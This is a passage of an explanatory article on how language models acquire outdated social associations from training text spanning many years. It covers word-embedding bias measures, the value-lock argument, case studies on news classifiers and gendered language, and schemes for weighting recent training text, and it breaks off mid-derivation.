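# Outdated social associations in language models, and whether favouring recent training text corrects them

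## How text from different years becomes one set of associations

A language model is a computer program that learns the statistics of written text and uses them to predict or produce more text. Its training text can span many years, including Victorian novels, newspaper stories from the 1990s and last month's forum posts. Along with grammar and facts, the model learns social associations, which are measurable links between a social group and a trait, role or evaluation (women and nursing, for example). These associations can lag behind the norms of the model's users. An obvious remedy is to favour recent text in training, but whether that helps depends on how a model acquires associations. This process is easiest to see in word embeddings, an older and simpler technology.

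### From word counts to vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or passage. Training sets the numbers so that items with similar contexts get similar lists. The list is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, so words can be described as near each other or pointing in the same direction.

A static embedding gives a word one vector everywhere. The best-known methods for making one, word2vec and GloVe, work from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words turn up within a few words of each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, spell out what such methods learn. Slide a window along the text and count the pairs inside it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ share a window, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their overall frequencies. If the two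 words had nothing to do with each other, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$, so the informative quantity is roughly

$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive for pairs that meet more often than chance and negative for pairs that avoid each other. The full table has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Training compresses it to its few hundred strongest patterns (the top eigenvectors, in the language of linear algebra), and a word's vector is its position on each of them. Nothing else goes in: no dictionary and no dates.

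Because of this compression, an association can survive the deletion of sentences that directly pair its words. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) examines the regularity by which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and notes that it persists even after all the word pairs that make up the relation are deleted from the corpus. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months of the year occur together, and the months still arranged themselves in a circle. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the season and preserve the arrangement. Similarly, "nurse" might stay near "she" through its links to "matron" and "midwife" after the direct pairings were removed. That is a guess, since the evidence concerns calendar words and analogies, but it is a reason to doubt that deleting the offending sentences removes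 the association.

### Measuring an association

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\vec a,\vec b)=\frac{\vec a\cdot\vec b}{\lVert\vec a\rVert\,\lVert\vec b\rVert}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on it; the journal *Science* published the work in 2017. Their model was the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how fast people pair one concept with another. WEAT replaces reaction times with cosines. It takes two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say, female and male words), and gives any word $w$ an association score:

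$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b).$$

A positive score means that $w$ lies closer to the first set. To compare two groups of target words, $X$ and $Y$, the test then computes an effect size:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std\text{-}dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

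A two-dimensional toy example shows the arithmetic. "She" is (1, 0), "he" is (0, 1), and the vectors for four jobs are invented.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| librarian | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 |
| engineer | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| carpenter | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

With nurse and librarian as $X$ and engineer and carpenter as $Y$, the mean scores are +0.44 for $X$ and −0.44 for $Y$. Dividing the difference, 0.88, by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.50, gives a $d$ of 1.76. The maximum is 2, which $d$ reaches only if all the words within each group have the same score.

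To test significance, WEAT reshuffles the target words between the two groups and counts how often a random split separates them at least as strongly as the real one. The toy example's four words allow only six splits, so its p-value could never fall below one in six. The original gender lists have eight words a side, which allows 12,870 splits.

Caliskan and colleagues measured associations in GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. They found an effect size of 1.81 for male and female names with career and family words. The effect size was 1.50 for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, and 1.41 for European American and African American names with the same kind of words. They reproduced every human association they tried, but warn that these effect sizes cannot be compared directly with those from experiments on people, because the "subjects"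 here are words.

The test has some limits when used across decades. The effect size is relative, so adding 0.7 to all four scores in the table would make every job lean toward "she" but leave $d$ at 1.76. A general movement of job words toward women would therefore change the single-word scores but not the effect size. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that the word lists are usually small and that many studies include no neutral words for comparison. Word lists also work less well outside their own period. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) notes that the names common among Black and white American children were not distinctly different before the 1970s, so a list of names that signals race in recent text may signal very little in text from 1950.

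### What pooling does

Now put text from two periods into one corpus. Suppose that "nurse" goes with "she" rather than "he" in 90% of the old cases and 60% of the new ones, and that 80% of the cases are old. (The numbers are invented.) The pooled share is

$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=0.84.$$

A static embedding reflects only the combined figure of 84%, and the two figures behind it cannot be recovered from the embedding. The combined figure matches neither period's usage, but it is much closer to the older usage because more of the cases come from old text. To bring the share down to 70%, new text would have to supply two thirds of the cases.

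Each period's influence on a word's pooled vector depends on its share of the word's mentions, which can differ from its share of the text. If old writers mentioned nurses twice as often per page as recent writers, a corpus with 80% old pages would have about 89% of its mentions of nurses in those pages. The pooled vector is also not a simple average of an old vector and a new one, because the logarithm and the compression are applied after the counts are combined.

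Word vectors can carry a much later date than most of the text they were trained on. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes two sets of "2024" vectors that update the 2014 GloVe release. One set merges co-occurrence tables from web pages, Reddit and old books. The other was trained on a July 2024 copy of Wikipedia and newswire from 1994 to 2010, with the newswire included twice to offset Wikipedia's growth. Newswire makes up about 74% of that second corpus. These vectors cover new words such as "covid", "metoo" and "nonbinary", but a long-common word like "nurse" probably gets most of its associations from news stories published at least fourteen years before 2024. Carlson and colleagues tested vocabulary, analogies, word similarity and the tagging of names, but did not measure social associations.

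Pooling can win even when the designers set out to prevent it. Gillani and Levy (2019), in *Simple dynamic word embeddings for mapping perceptions in the public sphere*, gave each word a shared vector from the whole of a historical American corpus plus an offset for each decade:

$$E(w,t)=\gamma_w+\beta_w^{t}.$$

In the corrected version of Gillani and Levy's paper (coding errors had invalidated the first results), the shared part $\gamma_w$ was often ten to a hundred times longer than the offset. As a result, "internet" appeared among the nearest neighbours of "computer" in 1910. Separate embeddings for each decade, which Garg and colleagues had used to follow a century of stereotypes, avoided this because they had no vector for "computer" until the 1960s. Gillani and Levy suggest that different training settings might give the offsets more influence.

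### Why a contextual model need not average

In a static embedding, as Caliskan and colleagues put it, "all usages are lumped into a single vector". Modern language models are contextual. They compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs, from the words around it, and those words often give away the period. An ideal predictor would use them like this:

$$P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse},c)=\sum_t P(t\mid c)\,P(\text{she}\mid\text{nurse},t),$$

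where $c$ is the rest of the sentence and $t$ the period. If the sentence also contains a telegram, the old period is nearly certain and the answer is close to 90%. If the nurse sends a text message, it is close to 60%. If nothing hints at a date, the answer falls back to 84%. Training pushes a model in this direction, because getting the period right improves its predictions, but nobody builds the formula in. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple pair statistics first and more elaborate patterns on top of them, so the pooled table is probably where a contextual model starts.

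Real models do respond to such cues, at least in grammar. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings of the form "In 1960 there" and looked at the tense of the next verb. The models used "was" for early years and "is" or "will" for late ones. Across 13 models, the switch came on average within ten months of the end of the training data. Stating a date outside the sentence had much less effect. When the researchers told a small model, in its standing instructions, that the current year was some other year, it repeated that year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the point at which its verbs changed tense moved to the target in only 1.7% of cases. The highest rate among the other models they tried was 53.3%.

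*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to testing social attitudes than work on verb tense does. Its 866 questions are based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, and each describes the period or kind of writer to imitate. When the researchers swapped in the wrong descriptions, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell by 6 to 14 points, so the model was using the descriptions. When the later GPT-6 was asked for a passage from 1884, a dating program usually placed its prose within four years of that date. Even when the style was right, the models could exaggerate whatever differs from present norms, including a period's view of women, and they sometimes made female characters too pious.

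### The dates of writing, crawling and use

So far, "old" and "new" have referred to the date of writing, which is the date that matters for the norms a text reflects. Dataset builders often know only the crawl date, when a program copied the page from the web. A third date is the date of use, when someone asks the finished model a question. A newspaper story written in 1998 and crawled in 2019 can influence an answer in 2026.

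The date of a web crawl is precise, but it is a poor guide to when the text was written. Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models, has scanned the web regularly since 2008, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a scan takes a median of 13.1 days. The pages collected in a scan can be of any age. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues looked for versions of Wikipedia articles in the training data of RedPajama, an open model. The data included an official Wikipedia copy from 2023, but over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before that year, mostly stray copies in the web crawls. Consistent with this, the model predicted the mid-2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues therefore distinguish the reported cutoff, which is the stated date of the data, from the effective cutoff, which is the date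 of the version the model matches most closely.

Repeated crawls can narrow the date of writing, since a text cannot be newer than its first capture. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) kept the full capture history for 26 crawls of German academic websites between 2012 and 2025. Of the distinct PDF texts, 58% appeared in more than one crawl, as did 32% of the web page texts. The first capture does not limit how old a text can be, so a novel from 1850 uploaded today looks new.

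People keep using a model after its training stops. Caliskan and colleagues noted that developers can, and often do, turn off learning completely once a product is in operation. From then on, the gap widens between the model's associations and those in newly written text. This widening is what temporal drift means here. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) adds that models transfer worse to text from later years than to text from earlier ones, though that result concerns prediction in general, not social groups.

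### What "bias" means

In machine learning, "bias" can be a neutral term for prior information. Caliskan and colleagues start from that meaning, then call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and call actions based on it "prejudiced".

In one sense of "bias", a biased embedding accurately records skewed text. The gender scores that Caliskan and colleagues computed for 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. An embedding with no gender associations would have recorded that workforce less accurately. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) also uses this sense, and develops a method for finding the sources of an embedding's bias.

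In the other meaning, bias is a harm to people. For example, the survey by Field and colleagues reports that classifiers for abusive language are more likely to flag tweets with features of African American English as offensive, and more likely to flag text that contains an identity term such as "black".

Whether an association is outdated does not determine whether it causes harm. Vectors trained on 1950s newspapers may strongly link nurses with women. That link may reflect the period accurately, and it harms nobody in a historian's study of the time. But if a program used the same vectors to rank job applications, it could push a man who applies for a nursing post down the list. An embedding trained only on this year's text would be current and would still carry this year's prejudices. An association score cannot show whether an embedding will cause harm, because it describes the vectors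 and not how people use them. It is also an uneven measure of opinion. Field and colleagues cite work in which embedding associations matched people's beliefs about gender better than their beliefs about race.

### The responses compared

Developers have three broad options for dealing with outdated associations. They can give recent text more weight in training, for instance by reducing a text's influence as it ages, which would pull the 84% in the nurse example toward 60%. They can keep the old text but label all text with its date, so that the model links 90% and 60% to their own periods. Or they can directly set the association to whatever figure they think is right, perhaps 50%, regardless of what people wrote in any year.

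## The case that old training text carries outdated norms into present use

Giving recent text more weight makes sense only if old text causes a model's outdated social associations. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the best-known argument that it does in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of the race to build larger language models. They used the term "value-lock" for the danger that products relying on a language model will keep older, less inclusive views of people in circulation after society has changed.

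### The value-lock argument

The argument begins with social movements, which do much of their work through language, by coining new terms and retelling familiar events from a different point of view. Bender and colleagues give the example of Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence toward Black people. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote and revised articles about earlier shootings, so a copy of Wikipedia from before the movement differs from a later one even in how it describes the same past events.

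A model trained on the earlier copy keeps the earlier account, because its data are static. Adding the later copy may not help much, since the new account can get lost among everything else in the training data. Bender and colleagues thought that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models from scratch often enough to keep up with changes in language. They allowed that fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a smaller selection of text, might work. But someone would have to find text that captures the new usage and work out how to test whether the model had learned it.

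The premise about cost has weakened most, because developers now release new versions of their models several times a year. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared people with more than 40 model set-ups on a task about the pronoun "they". Newer models kept displacing people from the top ten while the article was in preparation.

A new version need not mean a new mix of text, though. Take the invented corpus in which 80% of the mentions of nurses are old and the pooled share of "she" is 84%. Suppose the developer retrains from scratch and adds a tenth more mentions, all of them new:

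$$\frac{0.8\times0.9+0.3\times0.6}{1.1}\approx0.82.$$

The complete and expensive retraining has moved the association by two percentage points. Frequent updates add new usage sooner but leave a large amount of old text in the training data. This is the part of the value-lock argument that most directly supports weighting text by date. Each released model is also still trained on a snapshot of text. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), which catalogues biases in the design of AI systems, still lists "obsolete social attitudes" about gender roles among the results of such training.

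Recent text has its own gaps. Bender and colleagues note that a movement with little press coverage will hardly appear in the data, and that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests in favour of dramatic ones. They also discuss #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment and assault, which changed many people's views of what behaviour is acceptable. Men and women still differ significantly in what they count as sexual harassment online, so any rule a developer adopts will match some people's views and conflict with others'. Developers therefore can't decide which current norms a model should follow just by filtering its training text by date.

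The delay could matter a good deal where a model stands in for public opinion. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) examines whether language models can simulate ordinary people's judgments of what is reasonable, which courts need in cases about negligence or consent. In nearly 10,000 simulated judgments, the models reproduced the main patterns in how lay people reason. But the paper warns of a "democratic lag", in which a model reflects a past majority, and asks whether a negligence judgment in 2025 should depend on a model trained before #MeToo or the pandemic. It recommends avoiding such tools for questions on which attitudes are changing quickly, and retraining them regularly for some other uses.

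Models might also slow changes in people's attitudes. In the simulations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), people whose personal assistants held firmly to fixed values adapted more slowly when circumstances changed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the range of concepts in real conversations between people and chatbots narrowed around the release of new model versions. If that pattern is real, frequent releases do not solve the problem and may even contribute to it. Neither paper varied the age of the training text, so their results bear on the harm a lag would do rather than on its cause.

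### A news classifier with old labels and old vectors

Bender and colleagues made an argument about value-lock but did not measure it. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) provide a concrete case, a program from their own research that tags news stories by topic. The program first turns an article's words into vectors, using word2vec embeddings trained on Google News. A classifier then uses the vectors to give a probability for each of 600 topic labels. The classifier learned from *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, which the newspaper's staff had labelled by subject.

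The label "blacks" struck the researchers as antiquated and othering when it appeared in their tool, and they investigated what the classifier had associated with it. Staff had applied the label to 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the corpus, making it the 52nd most common. Both the label and the word "blacks" in the articles became less frequent over the twenty years, but the classifier pooled all the years, so it could not account for this decline.

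Bhargava and colleagues assembled four sets of articles:

| Set | Articles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | Training articles with the label "blacks" |
| B | 5,000 | Training articles without it |
| C | 437 | News outlets serving Black communities in the US, April 2023 |
| D | 8,163 | National US news outlets, April 2023 |

They then used LIME, which makes many small changes to a text and records how the prediction changes, to estimate how much each word contributes. They randomly chose twenty articles from each set, all scoring above 0.2 (the probability at which their tool displays a label), and ran 1,000 altered versions of each. They also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in every set.

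Words such as "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" made an article more likely to get the label. Terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people were not among the influential words. The top articles in sets A and D were largely about police, juries and lawsuits, while those from the Black outlets had less about policing and more stories about individuals. Among articles that passed the threshold, those from Black outlets scored lower than those from any other set, although the researchers had expected set C to rank second, after set A.

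Bhargava and colleagues read the low scores in set C as a sign of drift between the training material and the way these outlets write. That may be right, but set C differs from the training material in both period and outlet. The comparison includes no articles from Black outlets of the 1990s, and the classifier might have scored those just as low. If so, the problem is that the training newspaper never portrayed Black Americans as the Black press did, and more recent articles from the same newspaper might not help.

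The tests on particular news events are more relevant to the question of outdated norms. Two stories dealt with discrimination against Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifier gave the CNN story a score of 0.04 for "blacks" and tagged it as health news. It gave the Fox News story 0.35, mainly because the story contained the word "racism". Of four other stories, all about Black Lives Matter, three scored between 0.65 and 0.77, with "Black" as the strongest predictor. The fourth, a Fox News story about the movement's fundraising, scored 0.02 because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM".

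These results involve at least three different faults, and newer text would help with only some of them:

- **Old labels.** The stories about anti-Asian hate had no suitable label to receive. The *Times* corpus did contain labels for Asian topics, but they were too rare to make the list of 600. No embedding, however recent, can produce a label that is not on the list. The false alarm on the Fox News story probably comes from the labelling too, since the label "discrimination" accompanied "blacks" about 17% of the time.
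- **Old vectors.** A classifier that has learned to react to one minority group will tend to react to others whose names have similar vectors. This could explain the influence of "Hispanic" and "women". The *Times* may also have written about these groups together, however, and the study cannot tell the two explanations apart.
- **New vocabulary.** Google released its vectors in 2013, the year in which the slogan "Black Lives Matter" first appeared. In older American news "BLM" mostly meant the Bureau of Land Management, which looks after federal land. Vectors from recent text would probably place it near "Black" and "protest", and a classifier trained on them could then have caught the fundraising story even with the old labels. Of all the failures, this is the one that recent text looks best suited to fix.

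All of this is inference, because Bhargava and colleagues did not replace one layer while keeping the other. Their sample was also only eight articles, picked by hand in areas where they already suspected mistakes, and they reported scores for six. This is enough to show that such errors occur, but not how often. On a strict reading, only two of the six scores are wrong, since a story about anti-Asian discrimination should get a low score for "blacks". One of those two is a false alarm that disappears if the threshold is raised from 0.2 to 0.4, and the three correct results stay correct.

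Savage (2025) overstates the finding when retelling it in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, writing that the model entirely missed stories that referred only to "BLM", although there was only one such story.

### Gendered language reform

A classifier built on word2vec is old technology. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of language models that write text, and it covered two reforms of English. The first, which goes back more than fifty years, replaces gendered role nouns such as "congressman" and "congresswoman" with "congressperson". The second, which is more recent, uses singular "they" for a particular person. The paper tested nine models, all now superseded: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, three Flan-T5 models from Google and three small Llama models from Meta.

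The materials were 52 sets of role nouns (only 12 for the GPT models), 40 sentences with a gap for a pronoun, and 40 first names. For each sentence $i$ the researchers took the model's probability for every variant $v$ in the set $V$ and computed the share of the gender-neutral one, $v_r$:

$$p(\text{reform}\mid i)=\frac{p(v_r\mid i)}{\sum_{v\in V}p(v\mid i)}.$$

If a model gave "congressperson" a probability of 0.02, "congresswoman" 0.03 and "congressman" 0.05, the share would be 0.2.

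In the first experiment, each prompt began with an instruction about style. Some asked for "correct", "natural" or otherwise good language. Others asked the model to sound progressive or conservative, or to follow a related value, such as inclusiveness or tradition. The researchers then checked which political instruction produced a share closest to that for "good" language. For pronouns, it was the conservative one, leaving out two Flan-T5 models that did not react to the political instructions as expected. For role nouns, the result was mixed when the prompts named a political group, but when they described values, "good" language was closer to the conservative side in almost every comparison.

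The second experiment varied how much the prompt drew attention to word choice. The GPT and Llama models mostly used more neutral forms when the prompt drew more attention to it. Converting the regression coefficients to probabilities in the usual logistic way gives Llama 3.1 a share of about 4% for singular "they" in a plain sentence, and about 80% after a note that the person uses they/them pronouns. Its share of neutral role nouns in a plain sentence was already about 28%.

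The older reform was much better established in the model than the newer one. One would expect this if training text lags behind norms, but also if the model were perfectly up to date, because English speakers also accept singular "they" for a named person less than they accept the older reform. Watson and colleagues did not compare the models with text from 2024, so their results show a preference for traditional forms but not whether that preference was outdated or reflected present-day bias.

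Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models, and OpenAI no longer provides the probabilities needed for the GPT part. The closest study is a follow-up from the same group, *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions* (Watson, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which asked four chat models, including GPT-4o, to revise sentences from personal web pages. It combined 527 sentences, three versions of each role noun and nine descriptions of the writer into 14,229 prompts. The models removed gendered nouns more often than neutral ones, and most often replaced the gendered nouns with something neutral.

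The models' shift toward neutral words is hard to explain by training text alone. The original sentences, which came from web crawls of 2020 to 2023, contained more gendered role nouns than neutral ones. If the models had simply reproduced text like that, their revisions should have shifted toward gendered nouns. The follow-up also included the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose base version had been tested in the earlier study. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but post-training is the obvious candidate for the cause of the shift. The models did not favour neutral words consistently. When they removed a neutral noun, their stated reason was more likely to be that the change made the sentence sound natural or standard.

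Tests of pronouns also show large gains. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) updated a 2023 benchmark in which a model is given a person's pronouns and must fill a gap with the right form. Without worked examples, accuracy for "they" was 31% in the original study, compared with 98.2% for GPT-4o and 99.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet in the update. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24%, but it also scored 21% for "he", so the difficulty was with the task rather than with a new norm. With a few examples, it reached 99.7% for "they".

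By 2026 the best model in Hartmann's comparison could tell whether "they" in a Reddit comment was plural, generic or about one specific person with 94.5% accuracy, against 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. It still did worse when "they" meant one specific person, the newest of the three uses, than when it was plural.

A model that can understand a pronoun, or use it on request, may not write it by default. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that successive generations of models still handle "he" and "she" best, "they" less well, and newly coined pronouns such as "xe" worst. Franziska Sofia Hafner, writing for the University of Oxford about experiments on 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, says that their internal representations of gender still rest on some of the internet's worst stereotypes, though users rarely see this.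 The models consistently linked transgender and gender-diverse identities with mental illness. If models' visible behaviour has changed but their underlying associations have not, the argument for changing the training text is stronger. But Hafner does not date these stereotypes, and stereotypes from the internet can be recent.

### Labels or embeddings?

Even if every result of the classifier study is correct, the embedding may have caused little of the harm. The word "blacks" in an article correlated at 0.82 with the label "blacks", so the labels closely followed a word that was already falling out of use. A classifier with new vectors and the same labels would still apply "blacks" to this year's stories and would still have no label for Asian Americans. Fixed labels also cause problems in evaluation. *Hatevolution* (2025) presents evidence that static test sets for hate speech become unreliable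 as the language of hate changes, so an up-to-date model could score lower than it should. On this view, developers should pay people to revise the labels, and the age of the raw text is secondary.

The objection is good for programs that sort text into categories but much weaker for language models, since the models that preferred traditional pronouns had no list of labels to choose from. Even the classifier had a suitable label for the fundraising story and failed to assign it because of an abbreviation. Labels are also training data. Those in the *Times* corpus record what the newspaper's staff thought a story was about between 1987 and 2007. Revising them therefore updates the training data, but recency weighting cannot revise them. A short half-life would give labels from 2007 more weight than those from 1987, but even the newest label would be older than Black Lives Matter.

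## How training can be weighted toward recent text

Recency weighting changes how much each piece of text counts but not the labels in the data set. Lowering the pooled share of "she" in the invented nurse example from 84% to 70% would require each new mention to count as much as eight old ones. If the old text were 15 years older than the new text, a developer could reach this ratio with a half-life of five years, meaning that a text's weight halves for every five years of its age.

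### Windows and decay curves

Let $w_a$ be the weight of a text that is $a$ years old, before scaling makes all the weights add up to 1. A fixed window of $W$ years keeps recent text and drops the rest:

$$w_a=\begin{cases}1 & a<W\\ 0 & a\ge W.\end{cases}$$

Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, report that early theoretical work on changing data mostly recommended windows, which limit training to data from a recent period. The drawback is that a text counts fully one day and not at all the next, and anything that appears only in older text is lost from the training data.

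Linear decay replaces the cliff with a slope:

$$w_a=1-\beta\,\frac{a}{L},$$

where $L$ is the age of the oldest text and $\beta$ the share of its weight that it has lost. Liu, Godahewa and colleagues (2023), in *Handling Concept Drift in Global Time Series Forecasting*, who worked with series of numbers and not with text, set $\beta$ to 0.9, which left the oldest observation with about a tenth of the newest one's weight.

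Under exponential decay a text loses the same fraction of its weight every year:

$$w_a=g^a,\qquad \text{half-life}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln g},$$

with $g$ between 0 and 1. A $g$ of 0.9 gives a half-life of about 6.6 years. The weight never quite reaches zero, but it gets there for practical purposes, which is awkward for a language model. Grammar and arithmetic have hardly changed in decades, and old text is still a good source for them.

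A mixture of several decay rates deals with this by letting the curve fall quickly at first and slowly later:

$$w_a=\sum_k z_k\,e^{-\lambda_k a}.$$

Here each $\lambda_k$ is a decay rate and $z_k$ is its share in the mixture. An equal mixture of two exponential curves, with half-lives of one and twenty years, gives a one-year-old text a weight of 0.73 and a ten-year-old text 0.35. A single exponential curve with the same weight at one year would give the ten-year-old text 0.04.

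### Weighting the loss or sampling more often

Developers can apply any of these curves in two ways. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number for how badly it predicts the text. Loss weighting multiplies the loss $\ell_i$ on each text by that text's weight, so that training minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Sampling picks text $i$ with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$, so recent texts appear more often, and it leaves the losses unchanged. On average, sampling and weighting the losses update the model in the same direction. For an embedding built from co-occurrence counts, the developer does not have to choose between the two methods and can multiply each year's counts by its weight before taking logarithms.

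A text with a loss weight of one eighth takes as much computing to process as a text with full weight, so in a large training run, loss weighting uses much of the computing on text that contributes little to training. Sampling avoids this waste, but it works on whole documents, whereas a loss weight can differ from word to word. Jain and Shenoy weight the loss in all their schemes. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for updating language models month by month, uses sampling. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly for language models.

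Sampling also repeats text when recent material is scarce. Eight passes over the same ten sentences about a group give the model more chances to learn them, but no more evidence about how people write. Jain and Shenoy observed the limits of repetition with photographs. They trained models on chunks of a million photos, each covering about three months, and made 25, 50 or 75 passes over every chunk before discarding it. More passes helped, but the gain levelled off. These models also started out about six percentage points less accurate than one trained on 60 months of photos together, and needed around three and a half years of updates to catch up. With text, the model may also memorise the repeated sentences word for word.

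### Decay that depends on the example

One curve for everything assumes that all text goes out of date at the same speed. Jain and Shenoy point out that some topics on social media are constant and others short-lived, and they let the mixture of decay rates depend on the example $x$:

$$w(x,a)=\sum_k z_k(x)\,e^{-\lambda_k a}.$$

The method uses 16 fixed rates, each twice the one before. A small neural network, the scorer, takes the example $x$ and outputs the shares $z_k(x)$. The most recent data is held back to train the scorer. Training alternates between updating the main model on the older data, using the current weights, and adjusting the scorer to reduce the main model's loss on the held-back data. A training pass takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as usual.

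The main experiment used 39 million photos from 2004 to 2014, and the task was to identify which of 712 world regions each photo was taken in. About 54 months of photos were used to train the model, the next six months to tune the scorer, and the last 60 months for testing. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 45.9% in the first test year to 41.0% in the fifth. With the scorer, it fell from 49.1% to 47.2%, so the advantage grew as the models aged. The best competing method, which ranks examples by loss and ignores their age, fell from 47.2% to 43.3%.

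Performance improved with each step from equal weights to a single exponential curve, then to a mixture of curves, and then to the scorer. Linear decay did somewhat worse than exponential decay. The scorer gave widely different weights to photos of the same age, and Jain and Shenoy attribute most of its lead over a single curve to this variation.

The method also improved accuracy on text, from 70.4% to 73.1% on later news headlines and from 45.9% to 49.6% on sorting scientific preprints by subject. On the same benchmark's photos from American high school yearbooks, another method was slightly better (83.7% against 82.8%), although the article describes the first as beating every competitor.

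These tasks all have a right answer, and none of them measures a social association. The scorer learns whatever weights improve prediction over the next few months of data. If a group appears in one sentence out of a hundred thousand, text about it contributes almost nothing to the prediction loss, so training does little to move the scorer toward a suitable half-life for that text.

### Fixed shares and chronological order

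Developers who update an existing model don't need an age curve at all. In continued pretraining, which resumes the training of a finished model on more raw text, they can reserve a fixed share of each update for new text. Li and colleagues divided web text into 114 monthly crawls. In round $t$, with a budget of $B$ tokens, they gave

$$\alpha B\ \text{ to the new month and }\ \frac{(1-\alpha)B}{t-1}\ \text{ to each earlier month.}$$

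The second part is replay, which mixes in old text so that the model does not forget it. Setting $\alpha$, the new month's share of the training budget, to $1/t$ treats all $t$ months alike, and setting it to one half favours the new month. An exponential version gave half the budget to the newest month, 2.5% to each of the ten months before it, and half the previous group's share to each earlier group of ten. A fixed share of 70% did better on most measures.

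A fixed share favours new text less than it appears to. With $\alpha$ at one half, the thirteenth month receives half a budget when it is new and then a little more in every later round. By the end it has received

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{13}+\tfrac1{14}+\dots+\tfrac1{113}\right)\approx1.6$$

monthly budgets, while the final month has received 0.5. Over the whole of training, the older month counts more than three times as much. A static embedding made from the combined counts would therefore lean toward old usage. If the method makes a language model more current, it does so because the new text comes last.

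Chronological order relies on this effect alone. Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained a model with six billion parameters on web crawls from 2018 to 2025, one year after another, with about 315 billion tokens for each year and no replay. The reason order matters is easiest to see in a very simple learner, which keeps an estimate $\theta$ and moves it a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each new observation $x$:

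$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta+\eta x.$$

After $a$ further observations, the weight of $x$ shrinks to $\eta(1-\eta)^a$. This is exponential decay with $g=1-\eta$, and Jain and Shenoy note that methods that learn from a stream of data implicitly discount the past in this way. In a word embedding, the decay would depend mostly on how often a word is mentioned, not on how many years pass, because a word's vector changes little while nobody uses the word. A language model shares its parameters among all words, so an update about one subject can damage what the model has learned about another. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) warns that training only on new data makes a model forget the old data, a problem that date labels reduce.

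Deliberate forgetting does not always help a model keep up with changing data. *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Straat, Abadi and colleagues, 2020) studied "weight decay", which shrinks a model's parameters and does not change the weights of training examples. Weight decay did not improve a simple classifier that tracked drifting data.

### Lag against noise

Each of these methods has a setting that makes old text count for less, but turning it up as far as possible can make the results worse, as some algebra shows. Suppose that an association changes by $d$ a year, and that each year's text gives a measurement of it with sampling variance $v$, which arises because the number of mentions is limited. The errors in different years are independent. Text that is $a$ years old gets the weight $(1-g)g^a$, and these weights add up to 1.

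The weighted average lags behind today's value by the drift multiplied by the average age of the text:

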